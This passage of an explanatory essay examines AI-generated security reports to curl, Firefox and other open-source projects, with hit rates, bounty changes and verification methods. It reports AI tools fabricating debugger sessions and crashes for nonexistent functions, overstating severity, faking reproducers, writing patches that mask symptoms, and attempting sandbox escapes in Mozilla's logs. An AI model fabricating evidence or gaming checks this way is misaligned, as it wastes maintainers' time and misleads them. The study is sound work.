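Removing the bounty takes away the sender's profit. curl did this in early 2026, after the share of reports it could confirm had fallen below 5%. Stenberg had expected the change to drive away some skilled researchers, and doubted it would stop people who thought they were helping. In the formula, p may rise while r falls.

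Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model this loss of coverage for deposits, submission limits and other rules that make reporting more burdensome. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. A new rule drives away some researchers but no attackers, who never file reports, so attackers win the race more often. The software vendor also has fewer reports to process. In their main example, a rule that cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 hurts the vendor when processing reports is cheap and helps it when processing is expensive. The processing cost above which the rule helps is generally higher for vendors with more to lose from an attack.

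The numbers are illustrative, and the model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit these rules are meant to have. It also assumes that the vendor keeps its bounty fixed. In the main example, a vendor that can lower its bounty to get fewer reports gains nothing from the rule. Success per researcher is a misleading way to judge such rules in real programs, because as researchers leave, each one who remains succeeds more often while total coverage falls. Oyama and colleagues suggest a safer test for the vendor, which is whether the money saved exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid reports of serious flaws.

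**Required tests** move work from the receiver to the sender. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks researchers to produce a working proof of concept before they submit, and the Ethereum Foundation discards reports without a reproducible one. Such a rule can change three terms of the formula together. In the earlier example, checking 1,000 findings with 50 true ones and no bounty lost $150,000. If a required test removed 10 of the true findings and 790 of the false ones, and cut the cost of a check to $100, the remaining 200 findings would cost $20,000 to check and yield $200,000. These figures are also invented, and the gain depends on few real flaws being hard to demonstrate. Oyama and colleagues mention a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and the people handling the reports closed them without a reward because they wanted proof that would have required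 an actual attack.

**Funding for checkers** adds hours for checking without changing the hit rate. In the example of the team with five checks a week, if someone paid for twenty more hours, ten more AI findings a week would become worth reading, because their 10% hit rate is above the 8% break-even. CNCF asks companies to fund professional triage and to free their own experts to help open-source projects.

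Funding also addresses a mismatch in V, because maintainers do the checking while most of the value of a fixed flaw in curl goes to the companies and people who use it. Checking a report can therefore be worthwhile for users as a group but not for the volunteer who does it. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can employ more developers. Customers who already had a contract kept full service during the July pause.

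## What happened when AI vulnerability reports reached open-source projects?

A vulnerability report describes a flaw in a program that attackers could exploit. People who find such flaws usually report them privately, so that the program's maintainers can fix them before attackers hear of them. Some projects reward correct reports through a bug bounty. A confirmed flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in a public catalogue that companies use to find out which of their programs need updating.

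curl offers an unusually detailed public record of what AI did to this system, because Stenberg, its lead developer, regularly publishes figures. His team also makes reports public once it has dealt with them, including the wrong ones. The team assigns curl's CVEs itself, so it normally decides what counts as a vulnerability in curl. It grades each one low, medium, high or critical. If a report describes a real fault that puts no user at meaningful risk, the team calls it "just a bug".

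Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) gives a baseline for curl's bug bounty. From the bounty's start in 2019 to the beginning of 2024, curl received 415 reports. It confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 77 (19%) mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% described neither, but they wasted little of the team's time because most were easy to recognise as rubbish.

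### Reports of flaws that did not exist

Stenberg wrote that post because of two reports that an AI had apparently made up. In autumn 2023, the day before curl published the details of a serious flaw, someone reported that the code changes for it had already leaked. The sender said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The report mixed up facts about older flaws, and Stenberg closed it quickly. The second report, on 28 December, was harder to dismiss. It described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and it was written in good English and proposed a fix. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He closed the report that afternoon, after several rounds of questions, and concluded that worthless reports take longer to dismiss when they look more convincing.

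Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation and helps several open-source projects sort their reports, issued a wider warning in December 2024. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as saying that the new reports looked potentially legitimate at first glance and so took time to refute. In sethmlarson.dev's *Slop security reports for open source* (2024), he blamed uncritical reporters and spurious scanner results as well as language models. He doubted that technology could do much about the problem, according to IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025).

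In May 2025 Stenberg started asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning anyone whose report he judged to be "AI slop" (careless AI output). He wrote in the announcement that curl had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (reproduced in Willison 2025). Neither measure lasted. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports from a talk by Stenberg that people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day.

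By early July 2025, only about 5% of the year's reports had identified a real vulnerability, a third of the earlier rate. AI may not explain the whole fall, because Stenberg classed only about 20% of the reports as AI slop, and excluding those would have raised the rate to only about 6%. He suspected AI had written many of the other bad reports too, but he couldn't tell.

The 5% also rests on very few cases: about three vulnerabilities in some fifty reports, at two reports a week. If each report had still had a 15% chance of being right, a count that low would have occurred less than one time in twenty, so the drop probably wasn't just bad luck. But the underlying rate could easily have been 3% or 10%.

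Stenberg's later estimates also show a drop in the share of reports that identified real flaws. He put it at under 5% for 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and in early 2026 he told his audience that it had fallen from one report in six to one in 20 or 30. The cumulative rate hides most of this drop because it includes the earlier, better years. The bounty had produced 81 confirmed vulnerabilities by July 2025, and Stenberg gave the total number of reports as 600 by late September in *Daniel's week, September 26, 2025*, an issue of his weekly email. Those figures give a rate of about 14%.

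### The same autumn, AI tools found real bugs

On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, reported a real one in curl. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg calls it the first report curl had received whose senders seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately, though he didn't know how much of the work the AI had done.

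In September, security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old way of logging in to file servers. The flaw was real, but attackers couldn't reach it because that part of the code was broken in another way. The curl team removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle used his own AI tools to report a vulnerability, which the team confirmed, and about twenty more possible issues.

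The first list from Rogers led to about 50 fixes, roughly a quarter of its items. More lists followed, and by mid-October the team had gone through 809 issues from the two tools and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*. That implies the team fixed only about 12% of the issues from later lists, which fits his impression that the easy fixes were mostly done.

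These rates aren't comparable with the 15% from the bounty's early years, because they count ordinary bugs as hits and leave out real faults that the team considered too minor to fix. Still, curl's maintainers welcomed lists on which five items in six led to no fix, while other reports were exhausting them. This was probably partly because the items were quick to check. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of the work on the first list in a couple of days. If each put in two ten-hour days, they spent about twelve minutes per item, whereas a formal vulnerability report takes several people hours. Obvious false alarms were also rare, and the maintainers often learned something even from the items they dismissed.

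Good and bad reports kept arriving at the same time. In one week of December 2025, curl received six reports, of which two were clearly AI slop and one described a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week, December 13, 2025*. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. One January week began with seven reports in sixteen hours, some of which described real bugs but none a vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week, January 16, 2026*.

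curl ended its bounty at the end of January. Rewards had ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought the top prize was why so many senders labelled their reports critical. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

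### What came after the bounty

At first it was hard to tell whether ending the bounty had helped. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might not make much difference. Later that month he noted that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether senders hadn't yet found where to send reports. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. One reason for returning was that GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports marked as invalid, or to label slop for later statistics.

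Then more reports came in than ever, and they were much better. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported about twice the volume of 2025, with 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the slop. He no longer considered slop a problem. Many of the reports that weren't confirmed as vulnerabilities still described real bugs or, as he noted in *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*, places where curl's documentation was unclear.

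The team's work did not decrease when the hit rate recovered. In mid-2025, two reports a week at a 5% hit rate meant about one real vulnerability every ten weeks and about two misses a week. By May 2026, reports were arriving daily, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Seven reports a week at 15% meant about one real vulnerability and six misses, so the number of misses had roughly tripled along with the hit rate. A real vulnerability also takes more work than a miss. After confirming it, Stenberg has to judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and write an advisory that explains it to users. He was spending almost all his days on this.

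In the same month, curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its skill at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the team a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the report's note on method, the AI had confirmed them itself by rechecking every candidate against the source code. After several hours of work, the curl team confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. Another finding was a bug but not a vulnerability, and the other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described those shortcomings. In those three cases, Mythos may have understood what the code did but been wrong to call it a vulnerability.

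The scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Mythos was evidently much better at finding bugs in curl than at identifying which ones were security vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, but one scan of one program is weak evidence for that. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone before Mythos scanned the code. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, had a result similar to Mythos's. *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* reports that a week's work on curl produced 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a vulnerability. The others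 were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

### A month without reports

Before the July pause, the curl team postponed its next release by two weeks because it expected many reports in August, according to Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). One person emailed Stenberg a report during the pause anyway, and he ignored it. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the team felt better within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation.

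No emergency came up in July, and no company bought a support contract, although a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability handled that month. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have assumed that somebody else would deal with any emergency.

The expected backlog of reports did not arrive after curl's pause. The project received seven reports in the first week of August and confirmed one low-severity vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026*. The low number is puzzling, because if people had kept finding flaws at the earlier pace, they would have been holding back about thirty reports, four or five of them correct. Some senders may have lost interest, and others may have sent their reports later. If a few real flaws went unreported, the pause reduced coverage in a way that can't be seen in the project's figures. Other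 security teams that Stenberg belongs to took no break, and the high rate of reports they were receiving hardly slowed.

### Five hits in 45, or 41?

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for scanning important open-source projects. The flaw was a use-after-free error, like the one in Firefox. A malicious server could use it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though only under conditions the curl team considered extremely hard to meet. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the flaw, which the team confirmed within hours. The team had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), and it brought curl's next release forward because of this one.

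Reports to curl increased further in October, reaching about ten a day over one weekend and the days after it, according to *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. The team responded by making most of the work public. Since 26 October, it has asked people to file suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on curl's public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit the minor flaws and doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work.

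The curl team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether. But if the team refuses to issue a CVE, the reporter can appeal to MITRE, which settles such disputes. One reporter did so over a bug that affected only web addresses with a stray dot in front, which hardly anyone would use. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with its decision. So the team instead raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

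On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities from a scan the project had requested. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last finding described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and the suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that had been reported.

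The hit rate is 11% (5 out of 45) if only vulnerabilities count as hits, and 91% (41 out of 45) if any real bug counts. The table gives both rates where they can be calculated from curl's figures.

| What people or tools sent to curl | Number | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, 2019 to 2023 | 415 | 15% | 34% |
| Reports, first half of 2025 | about 50 | 5% | no figure |
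| Reports, 2026 before November | hundreds | 15–16% in spring | about 58% |
| Vulnerabilities claimed by Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Vulnerabilities claimed by OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 91% |

The 58% combines the spring rate for vulnerabilities with Stenberg's estimate that about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 were bugs but not vulnerabilities. It suggests that AI-era reports identify a real fault considerably more often than the mostly human reports of 2019 to 2023 did.

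The relevant rate depends on the reader's purpose. A company deciding whether to rush out a security update needs the 11%, while a developer looking for mistakes to fix can use the 91%. Stenberg thought the findings were of high quality but that the scan was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Even the 91% overstates how useful the team found the scan, because many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had run into. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. At the invented prices used earlier, 11% is only just above the break-even hit rate.

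The 11% also looks worse than the spring's 15–16% partly because curl had become stricter. If the team had classed two more of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the rate would have been 16%. The hit rate counts every vulnerability equally, but the flaw that OSS Scanner found in September probably mattered more to curl's users than all five November vulnerabilities together.

### What other maintainers saw

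In April, Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were seeing more and better reports. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the same change were more likely to answer. Still, it seems unlikely that curl was a special case.

Other projects were still struggling after curl's slop had disappeared. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, described its security mailing list as almost unmanageable because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him and an engineer at GitHub, whose team was receiving many reports with no working demonstration or with attacks that did not hold up when checked. Torvalds was mainly objecting to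 duplicates, which can all be true, whereas GitHub's complaint about unproven reports was much like curl's a year before.

*Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes how one maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, sorts 20 to 40 reports a week, nearly all written by AI. Most of the work is explaining why some behaviour isn't a vulnerability. The maintainer has an AI agent examine each report, repeatedly challenges its conclusions, and usually has it write a long rebuttal for the AI at the other end. The maintainer pays much more attention after realising that a person is involved.

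Duplicate reports have also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, quotes his view that this secrecy makes little sense if anyone with a common tool can find the flaw the next day. Torvalds similarly argued in May that bugs found by AI are practically never secret, and that handling them on a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see one another's reports.

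HackerOne has advised its customers to narrow what they accept, use AI to sort the reports and have people oversee the sorting. It and its competitor Bugcrowd have added controls against AI spam. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, complained that organisations now take far longer to review good reports. He also no longer expects to send original research to some programmes he had contributed to for a decade, because they fail to distinguish him from a researcher with no credibility. A programme's hit rate wouldn't account for the research he doesn't send.

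None of these accounts gives a hit rate, so this section relies on curl's figures more than it should rely on any one project's. curl is old and has been tested far more heavily than most software, so it has fewer easy flaws for an AI to find. It also has people working on it full time, whereas many projects have a single maintainer working in their spare time. Its figures also can't separate the AI's accuracy from the sender's. In 2025 senders hid their use of AI, and by October 2026, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*, every one of the hundreds of reports from the last few months had involved AI to some extent, so there were no longer any purely human reports to compare them with.

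### Why did the reports get better?

Stenberg thinks the main reason is that the tools improved. In a discussion described by Elektroniktidningen, he told colleagues that HackerOne had changed almost nothing and that many projects that don't use it saw the same thing. The maintainers of glibc (a basic component of most Linux systems), Vim and Node.js agreed. The details of the reports also fit this explanation. Building a working demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but by October 2026, Stenberg wrote, it took "a prompt or two". He still found AI poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, but said the same of human reporters.

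The slop sent to curl vanished within weeks of the end of its bounty, so ending the bounty could have been the cause. But that can't explain why reports doubled when nobody was paying for them, or why they improved at projects that changed nothing. Money isn't needed to attract slop either. At the talk in February, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its dubious reports had increased by 600%. Removing the reward may still have driven off the senders who cared least about being right. GitHub, which does pay bounties, was still complaining in May about the kind of report that curl had stopped receiving, as one would expect if money mattered. But GitHub differs from curl in many other ways, and curl also switched platforms twice in the weeks when its slop vanished.

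A third possible cause is that users became more skilled. In autumn 2025, strangers were sending curl nonsense while Rogers and Fort were sending it real bugs, although anyone could use a capable AI by then. Stenberg concluded that a clever person with a good tool gets good results. However, Rogers and Fort were using specialised analysers rather than an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell how much of their success came from skill and how much from the tools. Most people who report a flaw to curl are doing so for the first time, so the project can't have trained them individually. Some of them now leave even the explanation to the AI, which suggests that a good report takes less skill than it used to.

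Better tools therefore look like the main cause, though ending the bounty may have sped up the change at curl. A project that kept paying bounties throughout and published its monthly hit rate would provide a much better test. If its slop also disappeared in March 2026, the end of curl's bounty had little to do with the change there.

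## What does a working demonstration of a flaw prove?

Many maintainers now ask anyone who reports a flaw to include a reproducer, which is an input or small program that triggers the flaw. For a browser, this might be a web page a few lines long that crashes it. A maintainer who opens the page in their own copy of the browser and sees the crash has independent evidence of a fault.

If a report only describes a crash, the maintainer has only the sender's word for it. In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg analyzes an AI-written report that named a faulty function and included a session from a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory, with the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash. The function did not exist, and the AI had made up both the session and the crash. A maintainer could have discovered this in seconds by searching for the function's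 name. If the AI had named a real function, the maintainer might have had to run the program to find out that nothing was wrong.

A reproducer that runs can still mislead. A script could print the text of a crash report without starting the program. CNCF describes less blatant cases that its maintainers have seen. Sometimes the AI copies code from the project, or writes something similar, and attacks that instead. CNCF treats this as a hint that the real application isn't vulnerable. Sometimes the demonstration is only a unit test, which runs one piece of the program by itself and doesn't show that an attacker could reach it. Maintainers therefore need to read the reproducer, build the program from their own source and send the input by the route an attacker would have to use.

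### Does it happen, is it a vulnerability, and does it matter?

Running a reproducer can show that a program misbehaves. The maintainer still has to decide whether the behaviour breaks the program's security rules and whether it matters to its users.

The rules come from a threat model, a statement of what the program promises to protect and from whom. curl's vulnerability policy lists many faults that the project would probably reject as vulnerabilities even though anyone could reproduce them. They include small memory leaks, attacks on curl's own test servers and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. A malicious server can already stall a transfer or send enormous amounts of data, so the project expects applications that use curl to cope with an ordinary crash. In an example from CNCF, a program that only runs for users who already have full control of the computer doesn't have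 a vulnerability just because it lets them do privileged things.

Some of these rules need interpreting. curl doesn't normally count a fault that appears only when another program uses curl in an undocumented way. But people can disagree about what the documentation means, as the policy acknowledges, and a crash can't settle that disagreement.

Projects also judge a flaw's importance differently. curl weighs how hard the flaw is to trigger, what privileges and settings an attack needs, and what harm could follow. Mozilla goes mostly by symptoms, according to its May 2026 post *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. If AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory while a program runs, reports a use-after-free error, Mozilla generally rates the bug as high-severity without trying to build an attack. It assumes that someone with enough patience could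 exploit any such bug. This makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves its engineers more time to fix bugs, but a "high" rating doesn't show that an attack would work. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer.

Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws the company had reported to Mozilla into attacks that could read and write a file on a target computer. After several hundred attempts and about $4,000 in computing fees, Claude had succeeded with two, and both attacks worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. Two is a minimum, since a better attacker might have done more with the same flaws.

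The sandbox also complicates the demonstrations. To test whether an attacker could escape from it, Mozilla lets the AI alter Firefox's code, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. The alteration stands in for an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process through another flaw. In another test, the AI altered the colour picker to imitate a choice that a user would normally make by hand. Altering the program under test would usually be a reason to reject a demonstration, but it is legitimate here because Mozilla has decided in advance which changes represent something an attacker or user could really do. A reader told that a sandbox escape "works" therefore also needs to know what the test assumed.

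### How much noise is there without a test?

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025 in a setup where it couldn't run code. He had already found a use-after-free error by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the error, told it to look for errors of that type, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times and counted the results.

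The model found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan also counted 28 false reports, so 8 of the model's 36 reports, or 22%, were correct. The three figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so at least one is slightly off or some runs count twice. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines instead, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But in the rest of the output he found a report of a similar flaw, in the code that logs users off, that was real and new to him. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. At the earlier invented price of $400 a check, checking would cost about $20,000 for each real flaw. Heelan still thought the model was worth using. He could judge its output unusually well because he had been auditing the same code himself,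 and a flaw that outsiders can reach over a network may be worth far more than the invented $5,000. Checking would have been much less worthwhile for the kernel's maintainers if he had sent them all the reports.

A newer model still had this problem. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, reports that Opus 4.6 could find up to a quarter of the flaws in single functions of C code, but with many false positives and inconsistent results from run to run. Walker was writing for ZeroPath, which sells a larger system built around such models and so benefits if readers conclude that a model alone isn't enough. But his result agrees with the experience of Mozilla, which had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by reading code and gave up on doing this at scale because of the false positives.

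### A contest where claims had to crash something

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source programs, with no human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. To score for a discovery, a system had to demonstrate the flaw by submitting an input that triggered abnormal behaviour when the organisers ran it. Checking a false claim therefore used some of the organisers' computer time, whereas checking a false report to curl takes up a volunteer's afternoon.

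Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The agency also credits them with finding 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues later reviewed the competition's records in *SoK* (2026) and counted 25 such flaws.

Much of this did not require AI. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws under good conditions. The teams' systems triggered 22 that this fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models. But a maintainer who has an input that crashes the program doesn't need to know which method produced it.

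Requiring a demonstration also discards some true findings. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran every input 100 times, but systems that tried it once discarded proofs that would have counted. AddressSanitizer could not detect another flaw, an arithmetic overflow, and only the system from Trail of Bits used the right detector for it. The flaw that o3 found in Linux could also be hard to reproduce because it depends on the timing of two connections. A filter that keeps only findings that cause a crash on the first attempt will tend to lose flaws like these, so some of the gain in its hit rate comes with a loss of coverage.

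A side task in the contest compared demonstrations with judgement. The organisers sent out 13 warnings of the kind that code-analysis tools produce, 8 of them valid, and asked the systems which were valid. Two teams' systems relied mainly on matching a warning to a crash they had already produced. One gave a single verdict and the other gave seven, all correct, but this method could not show that a warning was false. Two other systems relied mainly on a language model's judgement. They could assess all 13 warnings, and got 10 and 9 right.

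Team Atlanta's system, which won the contest, also looked for matching crashes, but it matched crashes to two of the invalid warnings. A crash near the location given in a warning doesn't prove that the warning is correct. Similarly, when a maintainer gets a working reproducer with an explanation of the cause, the reproducer confirms only that something goes wrong, and the explanation may still be mistaken.

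### What filtering did for Firefox

While Anthropic was still checking its first Firefox finding by hand, Claude produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Only about 20% of the 112 reports that Mozilla eventually received described vulnerabilities. Most of the others described real problems without security implications, such as crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The test cases were good evidence that something went wrong, but Mozilla still had to decide which problems affected security.

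Mozilla wanted that arrangement, which suggests that each check took little effort. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla grants that "skepticism is earned" after so many false AI reports to open-source projects, but it found these reports quick to verify. A project without Mozilla's staff and testing equipment might have found 112 crashes in two weeks much harder to handle.

Mozilla then built a system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The system essentially tells a model that some part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The system then runs the test and dismisses whatever it can't reproduce. Because Mozilla controls the machinery that runs the test and records the result, nobody has to rely on the model's account of what happened. Nobody is sent the model's failed attempts, either. Mozilla's logs contain many attempts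 to escape the sandbox by a method that an earlier redesign had blocked.

Using this system with Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security bugs for Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including bugs from other sources, it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Because Mozilla had to fix the bugs itself, its figures are better evidence of useful findings than an AI developer's count would be. They leave out candidates that the system rejected or engineers later dismissed, so they don't give a hit rate.

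It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the filter. Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for using them. It did not publish a comparison of the same model on the same code with and without the tests, which would separate the filter's effect from the model's.

True findings still required work after the filtering. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which the company says involved long days over several months.

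### How often do human reviewers agree with the model?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives separate figures for whether the flaws Mythos reported were real and how serious they were. By 22 May 2026, Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. People had assessed 1,752 of these by then. Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments, trying to reproduce each flaw and then judging its severity afresh.

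| Reviewers' verdict on findings that Mythos rated high or critical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Exaggerated severity ratings were therefore three times as common as false findings. If Anthropic had sent all 1,752 straight to maintainers with the model's own ratings, more than a third would have been marked urgent when they weren't. The outside firms' checks spared maintainers most of that burden, but they took time, and human review now limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws.

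By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from Mythos and other Claude models, and judged 94.2% valid. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts as valid both flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model, so the 94.2% mainly measures whether the faults exist. It is comparable to the 91% of OSS Scanner findings at curl that were real bugs, and may be just as far above the share that maintainers would call vulnerabilities. Anthropic hired the firms itself, and acknowledges that their verdicts are sometimes wrong.

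The reviewed findings are also only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard. Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious, so the rest could have a different hit rate.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable guide than the firms' verdicts, and maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The unpatched reports can't be assumed false, because patches take time, many maintainers are overloaded, and some fix a flaw without announcing it. The projects' own verdicts on most of these reports are unknown. Maintainers had received 3,225 of the reports without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings.

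### The proposed fix is a separate claim

AI reports increasingly come with a patch. An AI that offers a patch also claims that the change removes the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working. The maintainer can confirm that the flaw exists without learning anything about the patch.

A maintainer can partly check a patch by applying it and running the original reproducer again. Anthropic recommends doing this, then running the project's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything. It describes passing both checks as a minimum and recommends that maintainers review the patch as carefully as one from any outside contributor.

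Zhang and colleagues measured how many wrong patches these automatic checks miss. They gave two AI patching tools the planted flaws from the DARPA contest, together with inputs that triggered them. Both tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model when the results came out. Two reviewers then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check. Of the 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, 20 were wrong (37.7%), as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler tool specialised in security (45.6%). The models cost about $340 to run, and the review by hand took two person-weeks.

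The bad patches failed in several ways:

- Some hid the symptom. Faced with a loop that never ended, the AI would add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and leave the cause in place.
- Others blocked the one path that the reproducer used but left the flaw open to attack by another.
- A few changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which the project's tests didn't cover.
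- Some introduced a new bug, such as a memory leak.

The contest systems varied widely in accuracy. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32% of those from the security company Theori. A penalty for inaccurate submissions dropped Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

People make the same mistakes. Heelan's first fix for the flaw he had found by hand cleared the program's reference to a block of memory just after releasing it. While reading o3's report of the other flaw, he realised that a second connection could still use the memory between those two steps. He then found that o3 had proposed the same inadequate fix in some of its earlier reports and had noticed the problem in others. His fix could easily have passed a test that replayed the attack over a single connection.

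A maintainer may be safest treating an AI's patch as a clue to where the fault lies. CNCF asks reporters to include a patch and test it, but warns that the eventual fix may look quite different because maintainers know the code better.

### What should a good report contain?

Maintainers' published requirements overlap a good deal. For example, GitHub and CNCF both ask for a working demonstration. CNCF also asks that a person review the finding, the demonstration and the fix before sending them, and compare the finding with the project's threat model. Each part of a good report helps with a different decision.

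| Part of the report | What the maintainer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the code | Test the same program that the AI examined |
| A small reproducer that uses the program's real interfaces | See whether the fault occurs |
| The security rule that the fault breaks | Decide whether it is a vulnerability |
| The settings, privileges and user actions that an attack needs | Judge how much it matters |
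| A proposed fix and the tests it has passed | Start work on a patch, then check it separately |

The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* calls for reporters to disclose which AI model they used, the instructions they gave it, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, and whether anyone verified the result independently of the model's reasoning. It argues that the instructions have become the main evidence and the finished report only a summary of them.

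The number of attempts is useful to know, because a finding that appeared once in 100 runs, with nothing to back it up, deserves less of a maintainer's time than one that someone has tested. But the instructions are poor evidence. A maintainer can't confirm that the reporter used them, and running them again may produce something else. On the smaller body of code, o3 found Heelan's known flaw in 8% of runs, so a maintainer who repeated his request once would probably have got a false alarm or no finding. A reproducer is far more dependable, and a maintainer who has one usually doesn't need the instructions.

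The curl project also asks people who report flaws to explain them briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long explanations written by an AI.

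## Do an AI's own explanations help people check its claims?

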